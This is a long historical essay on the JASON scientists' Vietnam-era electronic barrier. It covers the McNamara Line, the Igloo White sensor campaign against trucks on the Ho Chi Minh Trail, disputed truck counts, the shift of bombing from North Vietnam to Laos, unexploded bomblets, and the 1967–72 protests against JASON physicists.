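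The staff also made the plan less ambitious. Aircraft would drop mines and sensors in areas of known infiltration and keep changing the locations, instead of maintaining one large minefield. The purpose was to kill some of the soldiers and porters, frighten the others and push them onto more difficult ground. This change came from the military planners, though the scientists' own doubts about the mines gave it some support.

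Aircraft probably laid only a small part of the full minefield, if they laid any of it in the form the scientists intended. The foot zone would have needed 13 million Gravel mines a month, or 156 million a year. Brush doesn't give the number laid, but he writes that the barrier against people on foot was never built as planned. Some antipersonnel mines did reach the Trail, where a French reporter quoted by Brush saw exploded ones along the roads. These are not evidence of a minefield on the planned scale, because the scientists had also planned to scatter mines along the roads to harass truck drivers.

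Testing the mines in small areas also went against the scientists' advice to surprise the North Vietnamese. Reconciling this advice with the need for tests would have been very difficult, and the scientists had not fully worked out how to do it.

In April the Chiefs recommended delaying the whole air-supported system until about 1 April 1968, so that the engineers could prove the equipment first. They also wanted more than 5,400 additional men, 47 aeroplanes and 24 helicopters. McNamara kept to the November date. He asked the State Department to seek permission from Laos and Thailand, and refused to open one of the Thai air bases the Chiefs had requested. The delay would have fit the scientists' advice to test before installing, but McNamara's deadline roughly matched the scientists' own timetable.

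### Sensors against trucks

The anti-truck part of the barrier stayed closest to the scientists' design. Westmoreland's planners made it an expansion of two existing bombing programmes in Laos, Steel Tiger and Tiger Hound, so it clearly added to the air war there from the beginning.

They also moved much of the work to the ground. Aircraft crews would relay the signals, instead of interpreting them, to an Infiltration Surveillance Center at Nakhon Phanom, a base in Thailand. Computers there would sort the signals before analysts looked at them, and the staff would pass targets to the air force. The scientists had proposed ground computers as a later improvement, so this change sped up something they already wanted. The system became known as Igloo White and operated until the end of 1972. Brush calls it a thorough implementation of the JASON plan, which is a reasonable description of the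 part against trucks.

### Building the McNamara Line

On 13 June 1967 McNamara authorised commanders to use the men and material for the ground line. By then the material could not reach Vietnam in time to finish the line by his own deadline of 1 November. Marines and navy engineers were hard at work by July. The Marines had divided the job into two phases. By November they were to clear the ground, put up the first obstacles and build some of the strongpoints. After the monsoon they were to complete the strongpoints farther west by July 1968.

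McNamara announced the project at a press conference on 7 September 1967. He said it would raise the alarm when enemy troops crossed, so that aircraft and artillery could attack them. Soldiers in Vietnam were calling it "McNamara's Line" the same day, according to a magazine report that Brush cites. The North Vietnamese already knew about that stretch, because they could see the builders bulldozing a strip 600 to 1,000 metres wide.

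Gunners fired on the men clearing the strip "like clay pigeons in a shooting gallery", as one writer put it. That month the North Vietnamese also began heavy attacks on the Marine positions along the DMZ. The Marines had to defend these positions and build the line at the same time, and most of the troops McNamara had approved for the line had still not arrived in the summer. Westmoreland partly blamed the Marines. He thought their work was poor and their commanders were not paying it enough attention, and he ordered them to do better. A Marine officer replied in effect that the task was hopeless, because "you'd have to build the zone all the way to India" and the enemy would probably still burrow under it.

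He had a point about the western end, because even a perfect line from the coast to the hills would have left the routes through Laos open. The air-laid minefield meant to cover some of those routes was still a trial.

### Khe Sanh and the end of the line

In January 1968 large North Vietnamese forces gathered around Khe Sanh, a Marine base in the north-western corner of South Vietnam. Westmoreland made its defence his first priority and gave it all the sensors and related equipment intended for the line along the DMZ. Aircraft dropped the sensors, which detected sound and ground vibrations, along the likely approaches to the base. They picked up movement almost immediately, and the defenders directed artillery and air strikes at places where troops seemed to be gathering.

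Westmoreland made the decision, although Garwin and other scientists helped with the technical side. The sensors now protected American troops from attack, which was quite different from their planned role in the barrier.

The siege ended in April. Colonel David Lownds, who commanded the Marines at Khe Sanh, later told a Senate committee that without the sensors "the casualties would have almost doubled". He was in a good position to judge, but his figure was an impression, and the sensors' effect is hard to separate from that of the shells and bombs. Kenneth Case, one of the Jasons, went further and said that the sensors were how the Marines got out, but his own group had promoted the technology. Still, commanders elsewhere in South Vietnam wanted sensors for their own bases after the battle. Their interest supported what Sharp and the Chiefs had both written in September 1966, that the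 barrier's components would be worth developing whatever happened to the project as a whole.

Work on the ground line stopped in early 1968. In March, soldiers near the DMZ told the *New York Times* that they had seen no work on it for many weeks. A captain who had taken part in several operations there said he had read about barbed wire and electronic devices along the zone, but "it just is not there". Brush gives no date for a formal cancellation, and the project seems to have lapsed while commanders dealt with more urgent problems.

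The immediate reason was that the sensors had gone to Khe Sanh. Brush also thinks the battle weakened the case for a line, because the North Vietnamese had nearly surrounded the base and could attack from any direction. Sensors were clearly useful in a ring around a base, but there was no comparable evidence that they would work along a fixed frontier. The line was still within reach of enemy artillery, and American commanders never had enough troops to build and man it properly while also fighting the war. McNamara, who had overruled most of the Chiefs to get the line started, was leaving the Pentagon.

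By March 1972 almost all American ground combat troops had left Vietnam, and one ground station in the north, near Quang Tri, was still monitoring sensors. The Americans had not handed the secret equipment over to the South Vietnamese army. The station had been picking up movement for weeks, and on 28 March American advisers began to receive many strong signals in daylight. Two days later three North Vietnamese divisions, with tanks and artillery, invaded across the DMZ.

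## Did the sensors work, and did the bombing fall?

When North Vietnam invaded the South in March 1972, the Americans had been using sensors to hunt trucks in Laos for more than four years. Igloo White had detected tens of thousands of trucks, and aircraft had destroyed many of them, but enough supplies had come through to sustain the war and then the invasion. The bombing of North Vietnam stopped in November 1968, but many of the aircraft then went to Laos.

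### From sensor to strike

Navy and air force crews dropped most of the sensors in strings of five or six, so that at least three in each string would survive. The network had some 20,000 sensors, according to *Igloo White* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2004). Some were versions of the parachute microphone that the scientists had chosen, and could pick up voices as well as engines. The most common type detected vibrations. It stuck in the ground like a dart, with only an antenna that looked like weeds left showing.

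The sensors' signals were too weak to reach Thailand, so converted airliners, each with a crew of 17 or 18, circled near the Trail day and night to relay them. At the end of 1970 the air force replaced the airliners with small single-engined aeroplanes that needed only a pilot, which exposed fewer people to enemy fire.

About 400 airmen, known as Task Force Alpha, staffed the surveillance centre at Nakhon Phanom. Two large IBM computers stored maps of the known roads and the position of every sensor. A convoy driving past a string of sensors set them off one after another, and analysts used the sequence to estimate the convoy's direction, speed and size. Thunder, wind and frogs could also set off the sensors.

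*The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), the air force's official history of the campaign, describes the most automated kind of attack, which the air force called Commando Bolt. Aircraft planted up to four strings of sensors along a busy road, with the sensors in each string about 660 feet apart. A truck doing ten miles an hour would take 45 seconds to get from one sensor to the next. An analyst worked out when the convoy would reach a point chosen in advance, and a controller radioed the place and time to the strike aircraft. The crew entered them in a small onboard computer, which gave the course, height and speed needed for the bombs to go off just as the trucks arrived. The crews found the place by loran, a radio navigation system, and often never saw a truck.

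The scientists had wanted the people who read the sensors to call in the aircraft, but most strikes did not work this way. General William Momyer, who ran the air war from Saigon as commander of the Seventh Air Force, did not want to reserve aircraft for the centre because he might need them elsewhere at short notice. The centre could usually only report a target to a flying command post, which decided whether to send aircraft. Deitchman visited in March 1968 and heard that air strikes followed about 15 per cent of detections. He feared that the centre had become "simply a sophisticated target detection system". In November 1968 the air force began letting the centre direct some strikes, but it took back most of this control within months, partly because the radios' range was too short.

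Nalty puts the cost of the surveillance equipment at $1.68 billion. Laser-guided bombs and changes to aircraft cost another $450 million, and operating expenses came to about $200 million a year. The scientists' estimate of $800 million a year is hard to compare with these figures, because most of it was for mines and cluster bombs.

### Trucks and soldiers

The system's first results were modest. From December 1967 to March 1968 the centre reported 4,665 possible targets. Nobody checked about half of them, because of bad weather, a shortage of aircraft and the fighting at Khe Sanh and elsewhere in the South. Aircrews confirmed only 547, or 12 per cent, and made 282 attacks, in which they claimed 384 trucks. These months were an unusually hard test, but even when crews reached the spot they often found no trucks, or lost sight of them under fog and trees.

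The part of the plan aimed at people on foot failed almost completely, because damp ruined the button bomblets whose noise was meant to trigger the sensors. Colonel Roland McCoskrie, who commanded an air wing at Nakhon Phanom, drove a staff car over some that had been lying outdoors, and none exploded. (Nalty calls them gravel mines, but his description fits the button bomblets.) Damp also ruined a larger type that could wound people.

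Dry explosives might not have helped much, because the Americans didn't know where the footpaths were. The siege of Khe Sanh cut short the only early trial against soldiers in Laos, and the centre did not have enough information to plan a systematic attack on the footpaths until late 1971. Igloo White was therefore used to find trucks for most of the time it operated.

### How many trucks?

The Seventh Air Force reported its results by dry season, roughly November to April, when the roads were passable. The table below shows its claims for trucks destroyed or damaged. The figure for the last season is Nalty's four-season total of 46,000 minus the figures for the first three. The other columns show the claims under two discounts that officials in Washington were using by the early 1970s.

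| Dry season | Air force claim | Less 30 per cent | Less 75 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–69 | 6,000 | 4,200 | 1,500 |
| 1969–70 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,500 |
| 1970–71 | 20,000 | 14,000 | 5,000 |
| 1971–72 | about 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,500 |

Analysts counted a truck if an aircrew reported hitting it or if an aerial photograph showed it wrecked. Both methods were unreliable. Most attacks on moving trucks were at night, when a crew might see only a fire or an explosion, and haze could distort even that. The North Vietnamese also put cans of fuel in wrecked trucks so that gunfire would start a convincing blaze.

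The analysts then used the truck count to estimate the supplies destroyed. In 1968–69 they assumed that each destroyed truck meant the loss of 2.09 tons of supplies and each damaged one 0.52 tons, so the season's 4,356 destroyed and 1,653 damaged trucks came to about 10,000 tons. They added an allowance for every fire or explosion at a depot and subtracted the total from the tonnage they thought had entered Laos. Their estimate of deaths was weaker still. They assumed that air attack had killed 5 per cent of the soldiers marching south. They then added a figure for truck crews, gunners and porters, based on the number and type of bombs dropped, and reached a total of 20,723. Nalty calls this "an exercise in metaphysics rather than mathematics", and the air force later stopped estimating deaths.

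The 30 per cent discount comes from the staff of a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee, who wrote in April 1971 that most American officials, air force officers among them, applied something like it. The staff added that the latest year's claims greatly exceeded the number of trucks the American embassy believed to be in all of North Vietnam. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted pilots' claims by 75 per cent, but the magazine calls this formula arbitrary. (Nalty has the Defense Intelligence Agency encouraging the air force's method of counting. It may have changed its mind, or its analysts may have disagreed.)

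The CIA also objected to counting trucks at all. Its analysts thought the only useful measure was what the enemy did in South Vietnam. If North Vietnamese units there could still fight when they chose, the bombing was at most an inconvenience, however many trucks it destroyed. The agency said its "highly reliable sources" reported that enough supplies were arriving.

The air force historian Eduard Mark has partly defended the claims. He found that they roughly matched the number of trucks North Vietnam imported, and he thought this made them a reasonable basis for discussion. Nalty's import figures support him for the first two seasons. North Vietnam acquired fewer than 6,000 trucks a year from 1968 to 1970, or under 18,000 altogether, and by the spring of 1970 the air force had claimed about 16,000. The figures stop matching in the third season, when the air force claimed 20,000 more. The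 North Vietnamese could have repaired the trucks that were only damaged, but it is hard to see how they could have lost anything like 20,000 in one season and kept the Trail running. Imports rose in 1971, but North Vietnam was also preparing an invasion, and most of that year's Soviet trucks arrived well before it.

It is also unclear how many of these trucks the sensors helped to hit. The AC-130 gunship, a transport aircraft with guns and its own night-vision and infrared equipment, was the most effective weapon against trucks, and it mostly found its own targets. The Commando Bolt teams, which relied directly on the ground sensors, received credit for about 1,050 trucks in 1969–70, roughly a tenth of the season's total. Even that figure may be too high, because air force crews in these teams dropped bomblets whose fragments were too light to do much harm except to tyres, radiators and fuel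 tanks. General Alton Slay, a senior officer in the Seventh Air Force, did not think anyone could prove "that we killed a single truck" by this method.

Sensors could help in less direct ways, by showing which roads were busy or where convoys stopped for the day. After the first season the air force asked 159 people involved in the campaign, including gunship crews and staff officers, what had most influenced their planning. Twenty-seven per cent named the sensors and 56 per cent named what people had seen from the air. Almost three-quarters still rated the centre's contribution as valuable or highly valuable, but some respondents worked at the centre and so were not neutral.

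### What North Vietnam did about it

The scientists had worried most about anti-aircraft guns, and these soon multiplied. American intelligence estimated 166 guns in southern Laos at the end of November 1968 and 621 five months later, partly because the bombing halt in the North freed guns there to move across the border. By 1972 there were also missiles, which drove the gunships away from some of the busiest roads.

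The North Vietnamese also destroyed some sensors, set off others with animals, and hung buckets of urine in the trees to confuse a type that detected human scent. They could also have played recordings of truck engines near the sensors. They learned that the air force's daytime aircraft usually left in the late afternoon, before the gunships arrived, and sent convoys through in between.

Building more roads probably mattered more than any of these tricks. Thousands of soldiers and labourers repaired cratered roads, built bypasses, and hung branches and vines on trellises overhead. By January 1973 a truck could drive the length of the Trail under cover, except where it crossed a stream. Sensors were useless on a road the Americans hadn't found, and the network may eventually have included 12,000 miles of roads and trails.

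After the 1972 invasion, General Lucius Clay, who commanded the air force in the Pacific, asked how his staff had missed so many tanks, trucks and guns. C. V. Sturdevant, one of his analysts, answered that the sensors had covered only the roads the Americans knew about, and that much of the equipment had probably come by other roads. He thought a much larger sensor network might have detected the build-up, but that it would have been prohibitively expensive and too many lives would have been lost.

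### What still got through

Estimates of the supplies that reached South Vietnam differ widely. The Seventh Air Force calculated that only 18 per cent of the cargo entering Laos in the 1968–69 season got there. Thomas Thayer, who ran the Pentagon research agency's office for analysing the war, thought that more than two-thirds of what started down the Trail reached the battlefield. Part of the gap arises because the air force's missing 82 per cent included supplies stored for later and the food and fuel used by the people who ran the Trail. The rest depends on the truck counts and the tonnage values attached to them.

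In early 1969, President Nixon's new administration asked each agency for its view of the war. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's staff study quotes the result. The Joint Chiefs, the American command in Saigon, the CIA and the civilian side of the Pentagon all agreed that air attack was destroying 20 to 35 per cent of the supplies moving through Laos, but they disagreed about whether this mattered. The military thought North Vietnam could not replace the losses, while the CIA and the Pentagon civilians thought it easily could, because the forces in the South needed only 10 to 15 truckloads a day.

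The arithmetic supports the CIA's assessment. If bombing destroyed 35 per cent of the trucks, North Vietnam had to send 23 for 15 to arrive. It had allies to supply the trucks and, by the CIA's estimate, was using less than 15 per cent of the capacity of the roads under attack. The bombing of Laos as a whole achieved roughly the rate of destruction the barrier's designers had aimed for. They had hoped this would make Hanoi give up the route, but Hanoi kept using it.

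The bombing may still have limited the size of the war in the South. Some communist units there were desperately short of food in 1969, and General David Jones of the Seventh Air Force thought the bombing had helped to prevent another offensive as large as the one in 1968. But the 1968 offensive had also used up men and supplies, which could explain much of the shortage. Colonel Herman Gilster, an air force analyst, later suggested that North Vietnam may have invaded in 1972 because its stocks in the South were running down. Nalty thinks the campaigns only inconvenienced the enemy. North Vietnam could wait when supplies were short and attack when it had enough, so it never had to fight at a pace that the bombing could make impossible to supply.

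### What the Senate heard in 1970

President Nixon publicly acknowledged American military involvement in Laos in March 1970, and Congress began to ask about the sensors. That November, a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee held three days of hearings on what it called the electronic battlefield. Colonel Lownds, who had commanded the Marines at Khe Sanh, told the senators that sensors were "a valuable tool", though not a cure for all the problems of defending a fixed position. He said that a sensor was expendable, "which is something that your son and my son are not", and that sensors had done the work of manned outposts.

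His testimony was good evidence that sensors could help defend a base, and by then all the services had them in South Vietnam. But the testimony had little bearing on whether sensors could stop supplies in Laos. The air force also played a Senate committee a recording of men chopping down a tree to get at a sensor caught in its branches, followed by a crash and screams as the tree fell on them. The recording proved that the microphones worked, but by then the serious doubts were about the truck counts. The Foreign Relations subcommittee's staff set out those doubts the following spring.

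### Where the bombs fell

The next table compares the bombing of North Vietnam with the bombing of Laos. Most of the figures for 1965 to 1967 come from Gaddis, the Pentagon's historians and the barrier's designers. Most of the later ones come from Nalty, and the dates of the 1972 campaigns against the North come from Clodfelter's *Air Power and Limited War* (1987). Some figures are in sorties and others in tons, so they show the direction of change better than its exact size.

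| Period | North Vietnam | Laos |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 25,000 sorties, 63,000 tons | about 500 sorties a month in the south |
| 1966 | 12,000 attack sorties a month by October | about 5,000 sorties a month in the south |
| 1967 | 226,000 tons | roughly 8,000 sorties a month in the whole country by January 1968 |
| February and March 1968 | February sorties 62 per cent below the 1967 average | 5,000, then over 6,000 sorties a month in the south |
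| After the partial halt of 31 March 1968 | only the southern panhandle | about 140 sorties a day against the Trail before November |
| After the full halt of 1 November 1968 | regular bombing ends | about 620 sorties a day against the Trail |
| 1969 | no regular bombing | five times as many sorties in June as in June 1968, in the south |
| 1970 and 1971 | no regular bombing | campaigns against the Trail in both dry and wet seasons |
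| 1972 | May to October, and eleven days in December | the last campaign against the Trail ends in the spring |

In October 1966 American aircraft were flying about 17,000 sorties a month against North Vietnam and southern Laos combined. After the full halt to bombing North Vietnam, they flew about 18,600 a month against the Trail in Laos alone. The two totals may not count quite the same kinds of flight, but there is no sign in them that the bombing fell overall, and it moved from North Vietnam to Laos.

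A 1969 government estimate, quoted in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's study, put the number of civilians killed by American air strikes in North Vietnam at about 52,000. The bombing halt spared the North's towns for more than three years. Fewer people lived near the Trail, but the Seventh Air Force's estimate of deaths there included only soldiers and the people who worked for them, not villagers.

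The move also made the war safer for American airmen. The air force lost 541 aircraft in Rolling Thunder and fewer than a third as many in the four dry-season campaigns in Laos.

### Did the barrier replace the bombing?

Nalty writes that McNamara wanted to attack the Trail instead of bombing the North, and that in late 1968 the campaign in Laos took over as the shield for an American withdrawal, "as envisioned by the Jason Summer Study". The dates fit this reading. The bombing of the North ended on 1 November 1968, and Commando Hunt, the first full sensor-assisted campaign in Laos, began two weeks later.

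The documents do not show that the sensors led to the reduction in bombing. President Johnson said he ordered the partial halt in March to encourage Hanoi to negotiate. By then the sensors had been working in Laos for four months, with only 384 trucks claimed, and many of the sensors had gone to Khe Sanh. That record could not reasonably have justified a halt to bombing the North. The Seventh Air Force also ruled that Igloo White would add to its other attacks in Laos, not replace them.

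Kistiakowsky had argued in 1967 that a bombing halt should not wait until the barrier worked. The halt did come without waiting for that, but for reasons that had little to do with the barrier. When North Vietnam invaded the South in 1972, Nixon resumed bombing the North. Clodfelter judges those later campaigns more successful than Rolling Thunder, partly because an army attacking with tanks needs far more supplies than guerrillas do. Most of the scientists' case against bombing had rested on how few supplies the war in the South needed.

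### The reports and the halts of 1968

The scientists' influence on McNamara in 1966 is much better documented. The Pentagon's historians thought the first bombing study had a "powerful and perhaps decisive influence in McNamara's mind". He used it that autumn to argue against more sorties over the North, and in January 1967 he told two Senate committees that no bombing he could contemplate would significantly reduce the flow of men and supplies.

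But the same historians say the failure of that summer's fuel campaign also turned him against further escalation. The study probably strengthened a view he was already forming and gave him better arguments for it. That still mattered, because he had to defend the view against nearly every senior officer he dealt with.

McNamara could not prevent heavier bombing for long, and Johnson allowed it in 1967. That August, a Senate subcommittee under John Stennis heard McNamara and the military commanders disagree openly about the air war. It sided with the commanders, and Johnson relaxed some of the limits on targets. The United States dropped more than three times as much bomb tonnage on North Vietnam in 1967 as in 1965. The bombing would probably have been heavier still without McNamara's resistance, but how much heavier is a guess.

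The link to the bombing halts of 1968 is weaker. Poole (2012), in *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy 1965-1968*, records that on 1 November 1967 McNamara urged Johnson to stop bombing the North and negotiate a settlement in which the two sides would share power in the South. Three weeks later Johnson announced that McNamara would soon leave the Pentagon. The scientists' second study cannot have prompted McNamara's proposal, because it came about six weeks later, but it reached senior officials just before a new argument about the bombing began.

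The Tet offensive, a wave of attacks on South Vietnam's cities at the end of January 1968, started that argument. The attackers lost heavily, but the scale of the fighting shocked Americans, whose government had been telling them the war was going well. The military then asked for 206,000 more men. In March an antiwar senator, Eugene McCarthy, won over 40 per cent of the vote against Johnson in the New Hampshire primary. A group of senior outside advisers took part in a review of the war that led to the partial halt, and Clark Clifford, who had replaced McNamara, sided with those who wanted to wind the war down. Neither Nalty nor Poole mentions the scientists in connection with these decisions.

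Two years of reports, and McNamara's use of them, had plausibly made it easier for officials to believe that they would lose little by stopping the bombing. This is an inference, and a memo from March 1968 in which someone used the studies to argue for a halt would be much stronger evidence.

### New work for the freed aircraft

Critics could reasonably suspect that the sensors had an effect the scientists never intended, giving the air force a reason to bomb Laos with the aircraft that could no longer bomb the North. The figures are consistent with this, since the halt let commanders send 480 more aircraft a day against the Trail. The air force already had a use for them there, because it had been planning a sensor-assisted campaign since the summer.

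Nobody can show directly that the aircraft would have stayed on the ground without the sensors. Americans had been bombing the Trail since December 1964, three years before they dropped the first sensors on it. In late 1967 pilots were spotting as many as 150 to 250 trucks in a night by eye, far more than they could attack, and the commanders had never wanted to bomb less.

The administration also had its own strong reason to keep bombing. Nixon wanted to bring American troops home without letting North Vietnam build up for a final offensive, and attacks on the Trail were meant to buy time. When the agencies disagreed in 1969 about whether these attacks worked, his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, accepted the military commanders' more hopeful view, which suited the plan to withdraw. The sensors probably made that choice easier to defend, because they produced a steady supply of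 figures that seemed precise. Leonard Sullivan, a Pentagon official who doubted the project, admitted after a visit in 1968 that it was hard not to be "swept up in the beauty and majesty of the Task Force Alpha temple".

The documents show that the aircraft moved to Laos and that sensors guided some of them once they arrived. It is fair to infer that the sensor system helped justify the campaign and keep it going, but not that it caused the campaign.

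### The bomblets that did not explode

Bombs from these years are still hurting people in Laos. By commonly cited estimates, American aircraft dropped more than two million tons of bombs on the country between 1964 and 1973, including some 270 million bomblets from cluster bombs. As many as 80 million of the bomblets may not have exploded. Bomblets and other leftover munitions have killed or injured more than 20,000 people since the war ended, many of them farmers or children. Clearance teams have reached only a small part of the affected land.

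Only part of this bombing can be tied to the sensor system. Some of it came before the sensors. Some fell on northern Laos, where the United States was supporting the Laotian government in a separate war. Almost a sixth of the attack sorties over Laos in February 1968 went to the north. Along the Trail, many crews attacked trucks they had found on their own.

The sensors could not give a truck's exact position, which made bomblets a natural choice of weapon, as the scientists had recognised in 1966. Brigadier General William Evans, who handled sensor matters for the air force, told reporters in 1971, "We are not bombing a precise point on the ground". Every attack with bomblets would have left some unexploded, whether or not it hit a truck. The air force's published truck counts do not separate attacks prompted by sensors from other attacks, so they cannot show how many of the bomblets still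 in the ground were dropped because of a sensor.

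## Why did students and fellow physicists turn on the advisers?

According to Brown and colleagues, the first student protests against IDA took place in 1967 at Princeton, where IDA had a communications research centre. This was four years before students could read about the barrier. Columbia and Princeton were among the universities that formally sponsored IDA, so students could ask their own presidents why a university was helping to run a Pentagon contractor. When Columbia students occupied several buildings in April 1968, one of their demands was that the university leave IDA, and Columbia gave up its membership.

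That made no difference to JASON, because its members consulted for IDA as individuals, mostly in the summer, and could continue whatever their universities decided. By 1972 opponents were confronting named professors at their offices, lectures and homes.

### A quarrel inside physics

Some physicists had also begun to argue about what their profession owed the public. In 1967 Charles Schwartz, a theorist at Berkeley, sent *Physics Today* a letter opposing scientists' work on weapons, but the editors rejected it. He then proposed amending the constitution of the American Physical Society to let members take up political questions such as the war. Ienna and Turchetti note that the society's president at the time, Charles Townes, was one of JASON's senior advisers.

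The members voted the amendment down in 1968. Schmalzer, Chard and Botelho write in *Science for the People* that Schwartz and three others founded their own group at the society's New York meeting in January 1969, and nearly two hundred scientists came. The group soon took the name Scientists and Engineers for Social and Political Action (SESPA), and later became known as Science for the People. Members in Boston recalled that the vote had shown them there was "a physics establishment" to which they did not belong.

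Schwartz had come close to joining JASON. According to *Charles Schwartz* (Aaserud, 1987), he did his thesis work with Zacharias's group at MIT, Sidney Drell, later a Jason, took him to Stanford as a young researcher, and he joined a JASON summer study in 1962 as a junior participant. JASON did not invite him back, but his politics changed only in 1966 and 1967, so a grudge does not explain his campaign very well.

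### What became public, and when

Some antiwar activists knew a good deal about JASON by 1970, although Ienna and Turchetti write that scientists who opposed the war knew nothing about it until 1971. In April 1970 an antiwar student organisation published secret minutes of a JASON seminar, held in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in the summer of 1967, on how social scientists might help to defeat insurgents in Thailand. In the minutes Murray Gell-Mann asks what effect "increasing police density or ear cutting, or other negatives" would have on villagers' attitudes. The published extracts don't show whether he was suggesting these measures or asking about something he had heard of, but opponents in New York, Paris and Berkeley all quoted the line in 1972. Another group published a list of 43 JASON members the same year.

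The Pentagon Papers, which newspapers began to print in June 1971, made the Vietnam study itself public. The edition released by Senator Mike Gravel included the central part of the barrier recommendation, with the monthly quantities of mines and cluster bombs. Opponents reprinted these figures repeatedly. They could not know how little of the minefield the military had laid, and they generally wrote as if the plan and the war in Laos were the same.

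Regular pickets did not begin until nine months after the Pentagon Papers came out. The larger protests all came after North Vietnam invaded the South at the end of March 1972 and the United States resumed bombing the North. The people who occupied Columbia's physics building said they were protesting "the intensification of the air war". In Europe that summer, protesters talked about laser-guided bombs and damage to North Vietnam's dikes. They had learned from the Pentagon Papers whom to blame, but so many people probably would not have come out without the new bombing.

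### Columbia, spring 1972

Five Columbia physicists were Jasons: Norman Christ, Henry Foley, Richard Garwin, Leon Lederman and Malvin Ruderman. From March, SESPA members picketed the front door of Pupin, the physics building, every Wednesday, according to that October's Physics Today. On 24 April they began a four-day occupation of the building, together with Columbia students and with professors from twenty colleges and universities in the New York area.

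In Science for the People's *Hasten, Jason, Guard the Nation* (1972), the occupiers stressed that they had not asked Columbia to dismiss anyone. They said they were appealing to the Jasons' consciences, urging them to renounce JASON and help end the war, as Daniel Ellsberg had done by leaking the Pentagon Papers. Foley told Physics Today that the aim was to force the Jasons to resign. Both descriptions are fair, since the protesters were not trying to remove anyone from Columbia, but their four-day occupation did put pressure on the Jasons to leave JASON.

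On 28 April Foley and Ruderman used a full page in the student newspaper to explain JASON. By the occupiers' account, the two professors implied that JASON had worked on the war only once, in 1966, mainly to condemn the bombing. They also wrote that members chose their own problems, and elsewhere they argued that military research would go on without JASON. The occupiers replied with IDA's annual reports, which showed work on counterinsurgency from 1964 and on Vietnam in 1967. They were right that the war work had continued after 1966, since JASON produced second studies of both the bombing and the barrier in 1967.

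Their evidence against Columbia was weaker. They had obtained a February 1964 letter in which an army research office asked the university's physics chairman for help and suggested that the army might help the university find money in return. The letter shows what the army hoped for, but it had nothing to do with JASON.

After the occupation, the campaign moved to the advisers' homes. In June, demonstrators picketed Ruderman's apartment house in Greenwich Village and handed out leaflets about him. In August, they held a 24-hour vigil at Foley's building, and he later received a couple of poison-pen letters. The other three lived outside Manhattan.

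### Paris, Rome and Corsica

Gell-Mann and Drell were on sabbatical in Europe that year. On 13 June Gell-Mann went to the Collège de France in Paris to lecture on quarks, the particles he had proposed as the building blocks of protons and neutrons. About a hundred people were waiting for him, many of them from a collective of university staff at Orsay, the site of a large nuclear physics laboratory outside Paris. They read out a leaflet about JASON over the protests of his French host. Then they asked how he could worry about the American countryside and not about some 20 million bomb craters in Vietnam, and whether he would condemn the bombing of the dikes. He said he was not free to answer.

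*European Confrontation Spoils Jason's Summer Vacation* (Weinrub, 1972) reprinted a translation of the report in *Le Monde*. According to the newspaper, Gell-Mann was due to speak at five o'clock, left the hall at 5:19, and then lectured to a much smaller audience in another room. *Physics Today* reported that he gave his lecture after the questions on the first day, and that college administrators escorted him to the street on the second. The collective said that its own members had put him out, and it gave the date as 13 June in its leaflet and 14 June on a poster. He may well have faced the protesters twice and managed to lecture only the first time.

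Demonstrators first confronted Drell in Rome at the beginning of July. They asked him to denounce American policy and his part in JASON. He refused, but he talked for ten minutes about JASON and advising the government, and they left. Fifteen minutes into his physics lecture, a larger group came in with a bullhorn, and he gathered his papers and left.

Three weeks later Drell was due to lecture at Cargèse, in Corsica, in the last week of a summer school. Twenty of the 25 to 30 students had signed a declaration against the presence of American scientists in JASON. On 24 July he found a message on the blackboards saying that the students would not let him speak of "pure" physics until he had denounced his participation and condemned American war crimes. Drell offered to discuss JASON at any time after his first lecture, but the protesters wanted the discussion first. He asked everyone who wanted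 the lecture to stand, and about five students did. The director, Maurice Lévy, gave the students until noon the next day to find a way for Drell to lecture. They did not, and the school closed a week early. Most of the students then protested against the "authoritarian way" in which Lévy had ended it.

The protesters had a better case for confronting Gell-Mann than for confronting Drell, because Gell-Mann's name was on the barrier report. The Cargèse students knew only that Drell had belonged to JASON in 1970 and that JASON had advised the Pentagon on this kind of warfare. The Orsay collective went further, declaring on its poster that all 43 people on the 1970 list had "participated directly in the American war of genocide". The list included Freeman Dyson, who had refused to work on the barrier.

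### Varenna and Batavia

Senior physicists joined the protest at Varenna, in northern Italy, so it could not be put down to angry young people, as the protests in Paris and Corsica could. At a summer school on the history of physics there in August, the physicists Jean-Marc Lévy-Leblond of Paris and Marcello Cini of Rome, who had examined American bombs for the Russell Tribunal, drafted a statement. About sixty people signed it, almost everyone at the school, including the presidents of the European and Italian physical societies, Hendrik Casimir and Giuliano Toraldo di Francia. The signers condemned scientists who had "willingly involved themselves in the waging of this war" and named JASON as an example. They also called for an immediate end to the bombing and a complete American withdrawal.

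They persuaded the school's organisers to give up a NATO grant but could not get the statement into the journals they wanted. The editors of *Nature* replied that the matter was outside their "parish".

In September supporters took the same statement to a conference on high-energy physics at Batavia, Illinois. Only 21 of more than 700 participants signed, most of them Europeans. Weinrub, who edited the European documents for SESPA's magazine, wondered whether American physicists were afraid of JASON's influence, served on advisory committees themselves, or were hiding behind political innocence.

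The physicists at Batavia probably did not support the war. Physics Today described a survey of American professors by Everett Ladd and Seymour Martin Lipset in the same issue as its report on the protests. Two-thirds of the physics faculty surveyed opposed the administration's Vietnam policy, as did 81 per cent of the most productive physicists at leading universities. Only 31 per cent of physics faculty approved of classified weapons research on campus. Many at Batavia probably agreed with the signers about the bombing but did not want to condemn colleagues, some of whom they knew well. Varenna was also a small meeting where participants had spent days discussing science and society, while some of the 700 people at Batavia may never have seen the statement.

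### Trieste

The largest confrontation took place in Trieste, in north-eastern Italy, where the International Centre for Theoretical Physics was to hold a symposium from 18 to 25 September on how physicists' picture of nature had developed. The symposium was also meant to celebrate the seventieth birthday of Paul Dirac, a founder of quantum theory. NATO was among the sponsors, and five Jasons were to attend: Eugene Wigner, John Wheeler, Townes, Steven Weinberg and Elliott Montroll.

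The organisers refused the Orsay collective's request to reconsider these invitations. Some of the people the collective approached were unsympathetic. Alfred Kastler, a French physicist and Nobel laureate, asked in July whether the collective would also refuse to support a meeting with Andrei Sakharov, who had worked on the Soviet hydrogen bomb before he became known for his views on arms control. Bruno Vitale, a physicist in Naples, collected signatures for a letter with a milder demand, that the symposium itself discuss the supposed neutrality of science and the role of scientists in the military, with the Jasons as expert witnesses.

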